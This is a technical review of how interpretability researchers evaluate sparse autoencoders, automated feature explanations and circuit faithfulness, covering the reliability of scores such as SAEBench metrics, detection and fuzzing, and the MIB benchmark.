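The evidence for its validity is indirect, because the artificial data tested a version of ordinary sparse probing. That version tracked true quality well, but it had a ceiling. With 16 latents per probe, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A score like this can identify bad SAEs but has little to say about which good one is best. (These similarities are much better than the recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found, but they cover only the latents' best matches and leave out most of the 16,384 features.)

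Most papers on SAEs propose small improvements, so Chanin also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, each trained three times. Only seven of the 34 scores showed differences between the SAEs that he could confidently distinguish from chance: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes and one of RAVEL. On several others, including SCR and the one-latent version of sparse probing, a different SAE scored best in each of the three training runs. Translation researchers also had trouble telling small differences in BLEU from chance, but they could at least ask people which translation was better.

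The average Spearman correlation between the scores also fell, from 0.44 when the SAEs were very different to 0.08 when they were similar. Reconstruction error was the most consistent score, but training that minimises it will naturally produce consistent values, and Korznikov and colleagues showed how little one can infer about features from it.

Chanin found a similar pattern of variation between runs on SAEs for two other language models, but his comparisons between SAEs rest on one language model and one family of artificial data. The artificial data also consists of sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs assume. If real models store some information differently, a score that is accurate on this data could still be inaccurate on real models.

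### SAEs for images

Some image datasets have detailed human labels, which give researchers something better to compare latents with. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used two such datasets in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). One contains bird photographs labelled with attributes such as the colour and pattern of each part of the bird, and the other contains everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained SAEs on the activations of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

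The first test compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Three existing scores did badly. The MonoSemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another, hardly changed across these conditions. FMS distinguished the conditions on images of everyday scenes but not on images of birds. CKNNA, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original activations remain neighbours in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The first two scores were designed to judge single latents, so averaging them over a whole SAE may partly explain their poor results.

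Klotz and colleagues proposed two replacements. For MATCHScore, they find up to three latents that together are active on the images with a given label. TAPAScore measures whether those latents respond to the attribute itself. An image editor changes one attribute, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, which should switch on the latents for "striped" and switch off those for "plain". Latents that only happened to be active on species with striped bellies would not respond. Both scores were clearly lower for the untrained SAE and random activations, with TAPAScore close to zero.

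The two scores sometimes ranked SAEs differently. For TopK SAEs on birds, MATCHScore mostly rose with the number of latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger SAE has more latents that can fit the labels by chance, and even untrained SAEs had higher MATCHScores when they were larger. Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score to correct for this, but the discrepancy remained. Across all SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated on birds, but their correlation was near zero or negative on everyday scenes.

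Of the scores discussed above, TAPAScore comes closest to testing a latent against something that people can check. But it covers only labelled concepts, and the vision model doesn't necessarily use a latent just because it corresponds to a human concept. Only TAPAScore's inventors have tested it so far.

### The scores and the six warning signs

Three of the signs separate SAEBench's scores from one another:

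| Score | Does training optimise it? | Do SAEs with random parts score well? | Is it too noisy for close variants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Recovered loss | Almost | Sometimes | No |
| Explanation score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse probing | No | Yes | Mostly |
| sae-probes | No | Yes | Less than most |
| RAVEL | No | Sometimes | No, for its best version |
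| SCR | No | No | Yes |
| TPP | No | No | Yes |

A completely random SAE scored near zero only on SCR and TPP, but Chanin advises against using either. A null baseline can show that a metric scores SAEs too highly, but not that it ranks trained SAEs in the wrong order. Detecting a wrong ranking requires known features or some other independent evidence of quality.

SCR and TPP depend most on implementation details, and their results can reverse when the number of removed latents changes. The problem is milder for recovered loss, which depends on the choice of baseline, and for ordinary sparse probing, which depends on the number of latents used. Sparse probing's rankings of the four similar SAEs with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

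None of the scores in the table has been well validated. Sparse probing has the best evidence, from 35 SAEs on one kind of artificial data, and nobody has been able to run such a test on RAVEL or explanation scores. It is also doubtful that any of the scores is linked to practical goals, since simpler methods have beaten SAEs at several of the tasks people wanted them for. sae-probes shows the fewest warning signs, but a score of 0.88 on it means much less given that a random SAE gets 0.75.

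## Do automated explanation scores measure how understandable a feature is?

Explanation scores test whether someone could predict when a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will be active from a short description of it. This is closer to what users want from an SAE than accurate reconstruction is. SAEs can have millions of latents, far too many for people to describe, so language models both write and grade the descriptions.

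### How the scoring works

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain single neurons in an older model, GPT-2. Researchers now apply it to SAEs in three steps:

1. They run the language model on a large collection of text and save passages that activate the latent.
2. They show some of these passages to another language model, the explainer, which writes a short description such as "units of measurement".
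3. They give the description to a judge, also a language model, which uses it to predict how the latent responds to other passages. Better predictions mean a higher score.

The main scores differ in what the judge has to do:

| Score | The judge's task | How researchers calculate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimate how strongly each token activates the latent | Pearson's correlation with the real activations |
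| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the latent at all | How well the answers separate activating passages from others |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent | How well the answers separate correct highlighting from incorrect |
| Purity | Rate how clearly a passage expresses the described concept | Whether the passages that activate the latent most express the concept |

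To calculate purity, researchers rank the passages by activation. At each passage that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of passages up to and including that one that express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first, second and fourth of four passages express the concept, purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92.

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to consider every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives. They estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70b, an open model, as the judge would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. SAEBench's explanation score is a form of detection.

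Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted sample passages. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Descriptions that are too broad

Suppose a latent activates only on citrus fruit, in 10 of every 100,000 passages. The explainer is given passages about lemon cake and orange juice and describes the latent as "food". The judge then uses this description to predict which of twenty passages activate the latent, where ten do and ten are random. It correctly marks all ten activating passages, since citrus fruit is food. If 5% of all passages mention food, it also wrongly marks an average of 0.5 of the ten random passages. Its average accuracy is 19.5 / 20, or 97.5%.

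| Description | Accuracy with ten random passages | Accuracy with ten passages about other food |
|---|---|---|
| "Citrus fruit" | 100% | 100% |
| "Food" | 97.5% | 50% |

Across the whole collection, "food" is a very poor description of the latent. It fits 5,000 of the 100,000 passages, but only 10 of those activate the latent, so predicting that a food passage will activate it is wrong 499 times out of 500. Testing on random passages doesn't reveal this because few of them are near misses, such as a passage about bread.

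In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 metrics give a lower score, as they should, to a concept that is too broad. They started with correct labels for the inputs that contain a unit's concept, then added the same number of wrong labels at random, which made the concept twice as broad. Pearson's correlation fell for over 99% of units when they calculated it on all inputs. To save money, researchers usually calculate simulation scores on a sample that mixes the strongest activations with random inputs. With that sampling, the correlation fell for only 60% of units.

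Rarity caused most of the failures. Nearly every metric detected the extra labels on idealised units active on more than 10% of inputs, but many stopped detecting them as the units activated less often. SAE latents usually activate very rarely. F1 and a few other metrics passed both this test and a companion test for descriptions that are too narrow.

Automated scores can also fail to detect descriptions that are too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that explainers given only the strongest activations produced concise, specific descriptions that missed many weaker activations. Researchers who also score a description only on the strongest activations will miss this error.

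### Scores that change with the sample

To calculate explanation scores, researchers have to choose a collection of text, a sample of passages from it and an explainer, which may word the same idea in different ways. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices affect the scores. They calculated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, using four text collections, five random samples of passages, two explainers and four wordings of each description.

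To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents is how much the same latent's score changes when the researchers change, for instance, the sample. If it is 0.01 and the variance between latents is 0.03, the ICC is 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero when the latents show no consistent differences. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B:

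| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on scores, except for fuzzing, but a new sample of passages could change a latent's score greatly. For one Pythia latent, the explainer wrote almost the same description, about algebraic equations, from all five samples. The latent's simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

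The top-ranked latents also changed from sample to sample. The ten best latents by simulation in two different samples overlapped no more than two random sets of ten would have, which is fewer than one latent on average. A researcher who used simulation to choose the most understandable latents for closer study would therefore have chosen different ones with each sample.

Differences between text collections are harder to interpret, because a latent may deserve different scores on different collections. For example, it may respond to a subject that is common on Wikipedia but absent from computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text.

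They then compared standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For every score on both models, pipeline choices explained more of the variation than SAE architecture did. Architecture explained 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus-8B and at most 3% in every other case.

Even the 15% may be too high. In the comparison of architectures on Apertus-8B, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two averaged 0.62. But the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62 in the experiment on explainers. Its apparent lead may therefore have come from a difference between the experiments, such as which latents they included.

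The scores may also be less reliable in this study than they have to be. For detection, the judge saw only ten activating and ten random passages per latent, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages. Fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there was little real difference between latents to measure.

The average simulation scores for the five samples are also suspiciously similar in the two models:

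| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Chance differences between passages should mostly cancel out over more than a hundred latents, and they shouldn't produce the same pattern in two unrelated models. One possible explanation is that each sample took passages from the same positions in every latent's ranking. If so, part of the variation comes from this study's set-up, and other researchers may not have the same problem.

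Explanation scores can still be stable when averaged over many latents, as averaged translation metrics are. Chanin's average scores hardly changed between runs with the same settings.

### Explanation scores and steering

One reason to look for understandable latents is to steer a model, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. Steering with a latent for cake, for example, should make the model write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better explanation scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five architectures and six levels of sparsity on each of three language models.

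The explanation score comes from SAEBench. For the steering score, a language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1), or 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

Kendall's correlation between the two scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the SAE with the better explanation score also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation was only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The explanation score is therefore a poor guide for choosing between architectures for steering.

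In any SAE, many latents have little effect on the model's output. To find those with more effect, Wang and colleagues amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores were about 53% higher with latents selected this way than with those chosen by the best earlier method. After this selection, the correlation between explanation scores and steering success fell to about zero.

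These results show that explanation scores predict steering poorly, but they don't show that the scores fail to measure understandability. An explanation score depends on which inputs activate a latent, while steering depends on what the latent's direction does to the output. A person can therefore know exactly when a latent is active without knowing how it affects the output.

Some latents with low scores are still understandable through their effects on a model's output, which the usual explanation scores don't measure. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made a model write words related to reputation, but they could find no simple description of the inputs that activated it, and its detection score was only 0.6. In their tests, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe.

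### Scoring without written explanations

A latent can get a low explanation score because it is hard to understand or because the explainer described it badly. To separate these causes, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) leaves out the description and adapts the word-intrusion test once used on topic models. The judge sees five short passages and has to find the only one that doesn't activate the latent. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

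Paulo and Belrose first took the test themselves, on 105 latents from SAEs for a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other passages were the ones that activated the latent most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so it was a good substitute for these human judges.

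They then compared other scores with the human results and found a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for fuzzing but only 0.48 for detection. The fuzzing result is the best evidence that an explanation score can measure something people would recognise as understandability. The comparison may favour fuzzing, because the intruder test, like fuzzing, highlights the active tokens and detection doesn't.

Van der Ben and colleagues reached nearly the opposite ranking. In their results, detection was the most stable score and fuzzing was unreliable under every change. Both results can be right, because a stable score isn't necessarily valid. The number of tests may also matter, since Paulo and Belrose gave the language model 100 prompts per latent.

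The intruder test is still fairly easy, because the intruder comes from passages that activate other latents and can be about almost anything. A judge can pick out a passage about football from four that mention citrus fruit without knowing whether the latent responds to all mentions of citrus fruit or only some.

### Latents that miss similar texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often latents fail to activate on such texts. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, but no description of the latent, and asked it to write ten similar passages. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

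In an SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had explanation scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Across all tested latents, the correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24.

The language model might have written poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 62 of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it. Without knowing which were which, they rated 79% of these new passages and 83% of real activating passages as indistinguishable from the latent's usual passages.

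Most high-scoring latents therefore responded to most similar texts, but a noticeable minority did not. The true share may differ, because the study excluded 79% of the latents it sampled from this SAE, which were either rarely active or needed more context than a short passage provides.

Explanation scores often don't detect low sensitivity, for the same reason that they don't detect broad descriptions. If a latent responds to only half of all harmful requests, the description "harmful requests" covers twice as many texts as it should. Ten random passages will hardly ever include a harmful request, so the latent can still get an excellent detection score even though anyone using it to find harmful requests would miss half of them.

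Explanation scores and sensitivity can also rank SAEs differently. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, while Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents had higher explanation scores. A researcher who chose an SAE's size by explanation score alone could therefore end up with latents that miss more of the relevant texts.

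### The scores and the six warning signs

The scores have been checked against human judgment in only two small studies, both led by Paulo, one of 81 descriptions and the other of 105 latents. Trivial baselines also score too well, as Chanin's SAE with random weights showed. Implementation details, above all the choice of passages, strongly affect the scores of single latents. The scores are only weakly linked to how well a latent works for steering, and only partly to how well it finds every text on a subject.

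Paulo and colleagues suggest using the scores as feedback to train explainers, but optimising for the scores directly could become a problem. An explainer trained on detection with random passages could learn to write broad descriptions, because these cover every activating passage and lose very little score on the random ones.

Researchers also use these scores to compare SAEs when the differences are too small or inconsistent to settle which is better. On Pythia-160M, the standard SAE beat the Matryoshka SAE by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the two were practically equal on fuzzing, and Matryoshka was slightly ahead on detection. A paper that reported only one of these scores could have favoured either architecture, depending on which score it used.

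## Do faithfulness scores show that a circuit explains a model's behaviour?

Researchers use explanation scores to evaluate single latents, but a circuit is meant to explain a whole behaviour. They usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. This test resembles deletion scores for saliency maps and shares some of their problems.

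### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and three Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

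Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 for the full model. To ablate a head, they replaced its activation with the head's average activation over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the information about grammar.

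If F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C is intact, their three criteria are:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: the two should still perform alike after the same components K are missing from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K.
- Minimality: every component v should matter, at least once some others are gone, so |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some K.

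Completeness is needed because models contain redundant components. If a model has two identical circuits that can each produce the answer, either one is perfectly faithful, but a researcher who reports only one has missed half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy in GPT-2. When they ablated all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated.

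Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, which means it kept 87% of it. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%. The circuit also passed the completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model, when those heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the most damaging sets to remove found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was only 0.1 away from the full model, so on faithfulness alone it was at least as good. The easier completeness tests showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, while the search for damaging sets found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

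### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Many later papers report faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N the full model, C the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the ablated one.

In this invented example, the full model's logit difference is 4.0, and the circuit is the same in every row. Only the values that replace the ablated activations change. The fourth column is the simple percentage that Wang and colleagues used.

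| Replacement values | Circuit | Everything ablated | Share of 4.0 | Faithfulness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over similar sentences | 3.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.79 |
| Activations from the sentence with the names swapped | 1.2 | −4.0 | 30% | 0.65 |
| Zeros | 5.0 | 0.0 | 125% | 1.25 |

In the second row, the fully ablated model behaves as if it had been given the swapped sentence, so it favours the wrong name by 4.0. The circuit then has to overcome components that favour the wrong name, which is harder than working alongside neutral ones. In the third row, the circuit scores higher than the full model, which can happen when ablation removes components that work against the right answer.

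Published faithfulness scores can also be far above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A circuit that triples the model's preference is not reproducing the model's behaviour, so a higher score isn't always better.

### The same circuit under other tests

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. The studies differed on six choices, including which replacement values to use and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them.

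Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit using other procedures. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating components, and ablating at every position in the sentence gave lower scores than ablating at specific positions. Depending on the procedure, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The procedure that best matched the original hypothesis ablated connections at specific positions and gave a median score well over 100%. Scores were also higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first.

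The score even depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across sentences. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 6.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4.5 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.75 / 3.25, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 138%. On real data, the second method gave much higher scores, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences, so some of its apparent faithfulness came from errors that cancelled out.

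A circuit may also fail on slightly different sentences. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found automatically on sentences with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on another variant of the task scored 0.33 on the two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences.

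Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Replacing activations with zeros tests whether the circuit can produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right one. Miller and colleagues found that even in tiny models built from a known program, the correct circuit depended on the ablation. They therefore recommend that researchers state exactly which task the circuit is supposed to perform. This would make a score of 87% easier to interpret, but it would not explain why scores differ so much between individual sentences.

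### Patching methods

Researchers face similar choices when they search for a circuit. In activation patching, they run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted one. They repeat the corrupted run, replacing one component's activation with its value from the clean run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component probably matters.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the key words and replacing them with similar words. Earlier research using noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle layers. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was two to five times lower with replaced words.

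On the indirect-object task, the two methods identified different heads. With noise, one head that helps the model appeared to harm it. Noise also disturbed the rest of the mechanism. The Name Mover Heads normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but with noise they attended almost equally to the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

The choice of metric also affected which heads Zhang and Nanda found. One head in Wang and colleagues' circuit pushes the model away from the right answer. Zhang and Nanda missed it when they replaced words and measured the correct name's probability, because the corrupted prompt had already lowered this probability to 0.03 and it could hardly fall further. They found the head when they measured the logit difference instead. They recommend replacing words and measuring logit differences wherever possible, although their own searches still missed much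 of the known circuit when they corrupted only one name.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed many of these choices so that researchers could compare methods. It covers four tasks, including indirect object identification and arithmetic, and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual, a similar prompt that supplies the replacement activations. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set.

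The benchmark scores a method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It plots faithfulness against size and calculates two areas:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

If faithfulness were 1.4 over half the range of sizes and 0.6 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.4. CPR is therefore suited to finding the components that help with a task, and CMD to explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

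This table shows several methods' distances on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and how well each method identified the connections of a circuit that Mueller and colleagues had built into another model. Guessing would score 0.5 on the second test, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | CMD in GPT-2 | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
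| Fast approximation, counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Fast approximation, average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Improved approximation (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |

CMD easily separates random circuits from serious attempts, which many scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can't do. But it agrees poorly with recovery of the known circuit. Patching each connection had the best CMD and the worst recovery, possibly because the method is so slow that Mueller and colleagues could run it on only a few examples. The fast approximation had a much better CMD but slightly worse recovery when it used counterfactual activations instead of averages. The better CMD is unsurprising, because the benchmark also uses counterfactual activations for scoring. The CMD and recovery scores come from different models, so the disagreement between them is only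 suggestive.

CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the easiest for people to understand. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the area. By the formula, a method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1% and everything from 2% upwards would score about 0.015, better than any method in the table.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, every entry had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, and the best earlier methods had scored in the same range. The results include no error margins, so the methods can't be ranked by these scores. One entry scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in another model, Qwen-2.5.

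The highest CPR on GPT-2 was 2.43, which means that the winning method's circuits had, on average, more than twice the full model's preference for the right answer. Circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43, yet the same method is listed with a CMD of 0.03, so it must have produced different circuits for the two scores. A method can therefore lead on both measures of faithfulness without finding any circuit that does well on both.

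### Several explanations for one behaviour

A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score even if other circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Suppose a behaviour takes five steps, and the model has two interchangeable components for each. Choosing one component per step gives 2⁵, or 32, different circuits, each of which is perfectly faithful and needs all five of its components. Only the completeness test would reveal that the model has all ten components available, and the number of subsets it requires checking grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

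Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that this problem may be fundamental. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*: several distinct circuits, or several high-level descriptions, can match the same behaviour equally well. Spare components explain only part of this, because researchers can agree on the components and still disagree about what those components compute.

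In the indirect-object task, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It could do this by choosing the name that occurs only once, or the name that differs from the last one mentioned. Both rules give the right answer on every ordinary sentence of this type, so no score calculated on those sentences can distinguish them. The rules differ when an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", comes before John gives her the drink, because both names then occur twice.

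Wang and colleagues wrote such examples because their circuit relies on detecting repeated names. On these, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the other name. The circuit helped them predict a new failure, which is better evidence of understanding than another faithfulness score on familiar sentences. But they acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Neither simple rule explains the 23% error rate, either.

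Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate the same problem with a single neuron. If every doctor in a set of training sentences is a man, a neuron that responds to them could represent "doctor" or "male". Only sentences about doctors who aren't male, or males who aren't doctors, can show whether a translation model that relies on the neuron is biased. Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive of behaviour on new inputs.

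### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, rather than looking for a circuit first. For example, a model that adds two-digit numbers might represent whether to carry a one. To test this, researchers run the model on 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and replace the part of the activations thought to represent the carry with the same part from 30 + 47, which requires none. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted answer.

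The variable does not have to correspond to particular neurons, so researchers first use an alignment map to transform the activations into new coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation that makes the swaps work as well as possible. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, DAS usually did best, while SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. When the task was to find where Gemma-2 represented the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, DAS averaged 77% across layers, neurons 63% and SAE latents 51%.

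Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that almost any algorithm can appear to match a network if the map between them is flexible enough. Suppose every addition problem produces a different activation vector. A map with no restrictions could work like a lookup table, identifying the problem from the vector, calculating whatever variable the proposed algorithm needs, and storing the result as a new coordinate. After a swap, the map could convert the coordinates back into a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The match would then come from the map, even if the network never calculated that variable.

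One reply is to restrict the map to a rotation, so that the test can still fail. DAS, which uses a rotation, averaged 31% for the carry variable in Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the variable along straight directions. If it doesn't, a rotation will miss a variable that is there, and Mueller and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the poor result.

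Arad and colleagues report that non-linear maps brought significant improvements in the 2025 competition. These maps may have found variables that rotations miss, or they may just have had more freedom to fit the hypothesis. The benchmark tests maps on new prompts, which catches a map that has memorised its training examples but not one that has learned to do the calculation in place of the model. A high alignment score is therefore more convincing when the map is simple and other plausible algorithms score badly with the same kind of map.

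### Scores and the assumptions behind them

Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu made a broader version of this criticism in May 2026. In *Position*, subtitled "Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims", they argue that researchers often report a good score as evidence of a cause without stating what else has to be true. They give examples for four methods:

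| Reported evidence | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Patching a component changes the output | The effect doesn't pass through a parallel or normally inactive route |
| Steering with an SAE latent changes behaviour | The latent is a basic feature of the model and can't be split further |
| An algorithm aligns well with the network | The search found real structure, not a coincidental fit |
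| Ablating the neurons linked to a concept has little effect | The network doesn't also store the concept elsewhere |

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three partly separated them, and two kept them apart. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people looked for the same problem and found it in 19 or 26, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

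Lin and Liu say that they chose the ten papers deliberately and that only one person assessed them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. The larger audit used only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and the assessors often disagreed. Its finding that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions means very little, since abstracts don't usually mention one.

The smaller audit is also harsh on Wang and colleagues. They searched for damaging sets, a test that could have disproved their claim, and reported that the circuit failed it, yet the audit records no such test. The table is more persuasive than the counts, because each gap in it follows from how the method works.

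### Proposals for auditing and evaluation

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called for a public platform where researchers could keep reviewing interpretability experiments after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that differences in their methods had made the results impossible to compare. The platform would collect replications, negative results and criticisms that now get lost in forum threads and private messages. Researchers could then write guidelines based on practices that work, such as trying several kinds of corrupted prompt. They warn against treating these guidelines as proof of quality, since a study could follow them and still be wrong.

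The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues proposes more specific tests, in five parts. Applied to a circuit, they ask roughly the following:

| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the components' importance scores match the measured effects of ablating them? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? |
| Stability | Do new random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts give the same result? |
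| Causal validity | Is the circuit necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? |
| Human interpretability | Do people predict the model better with the explanation than without it? |

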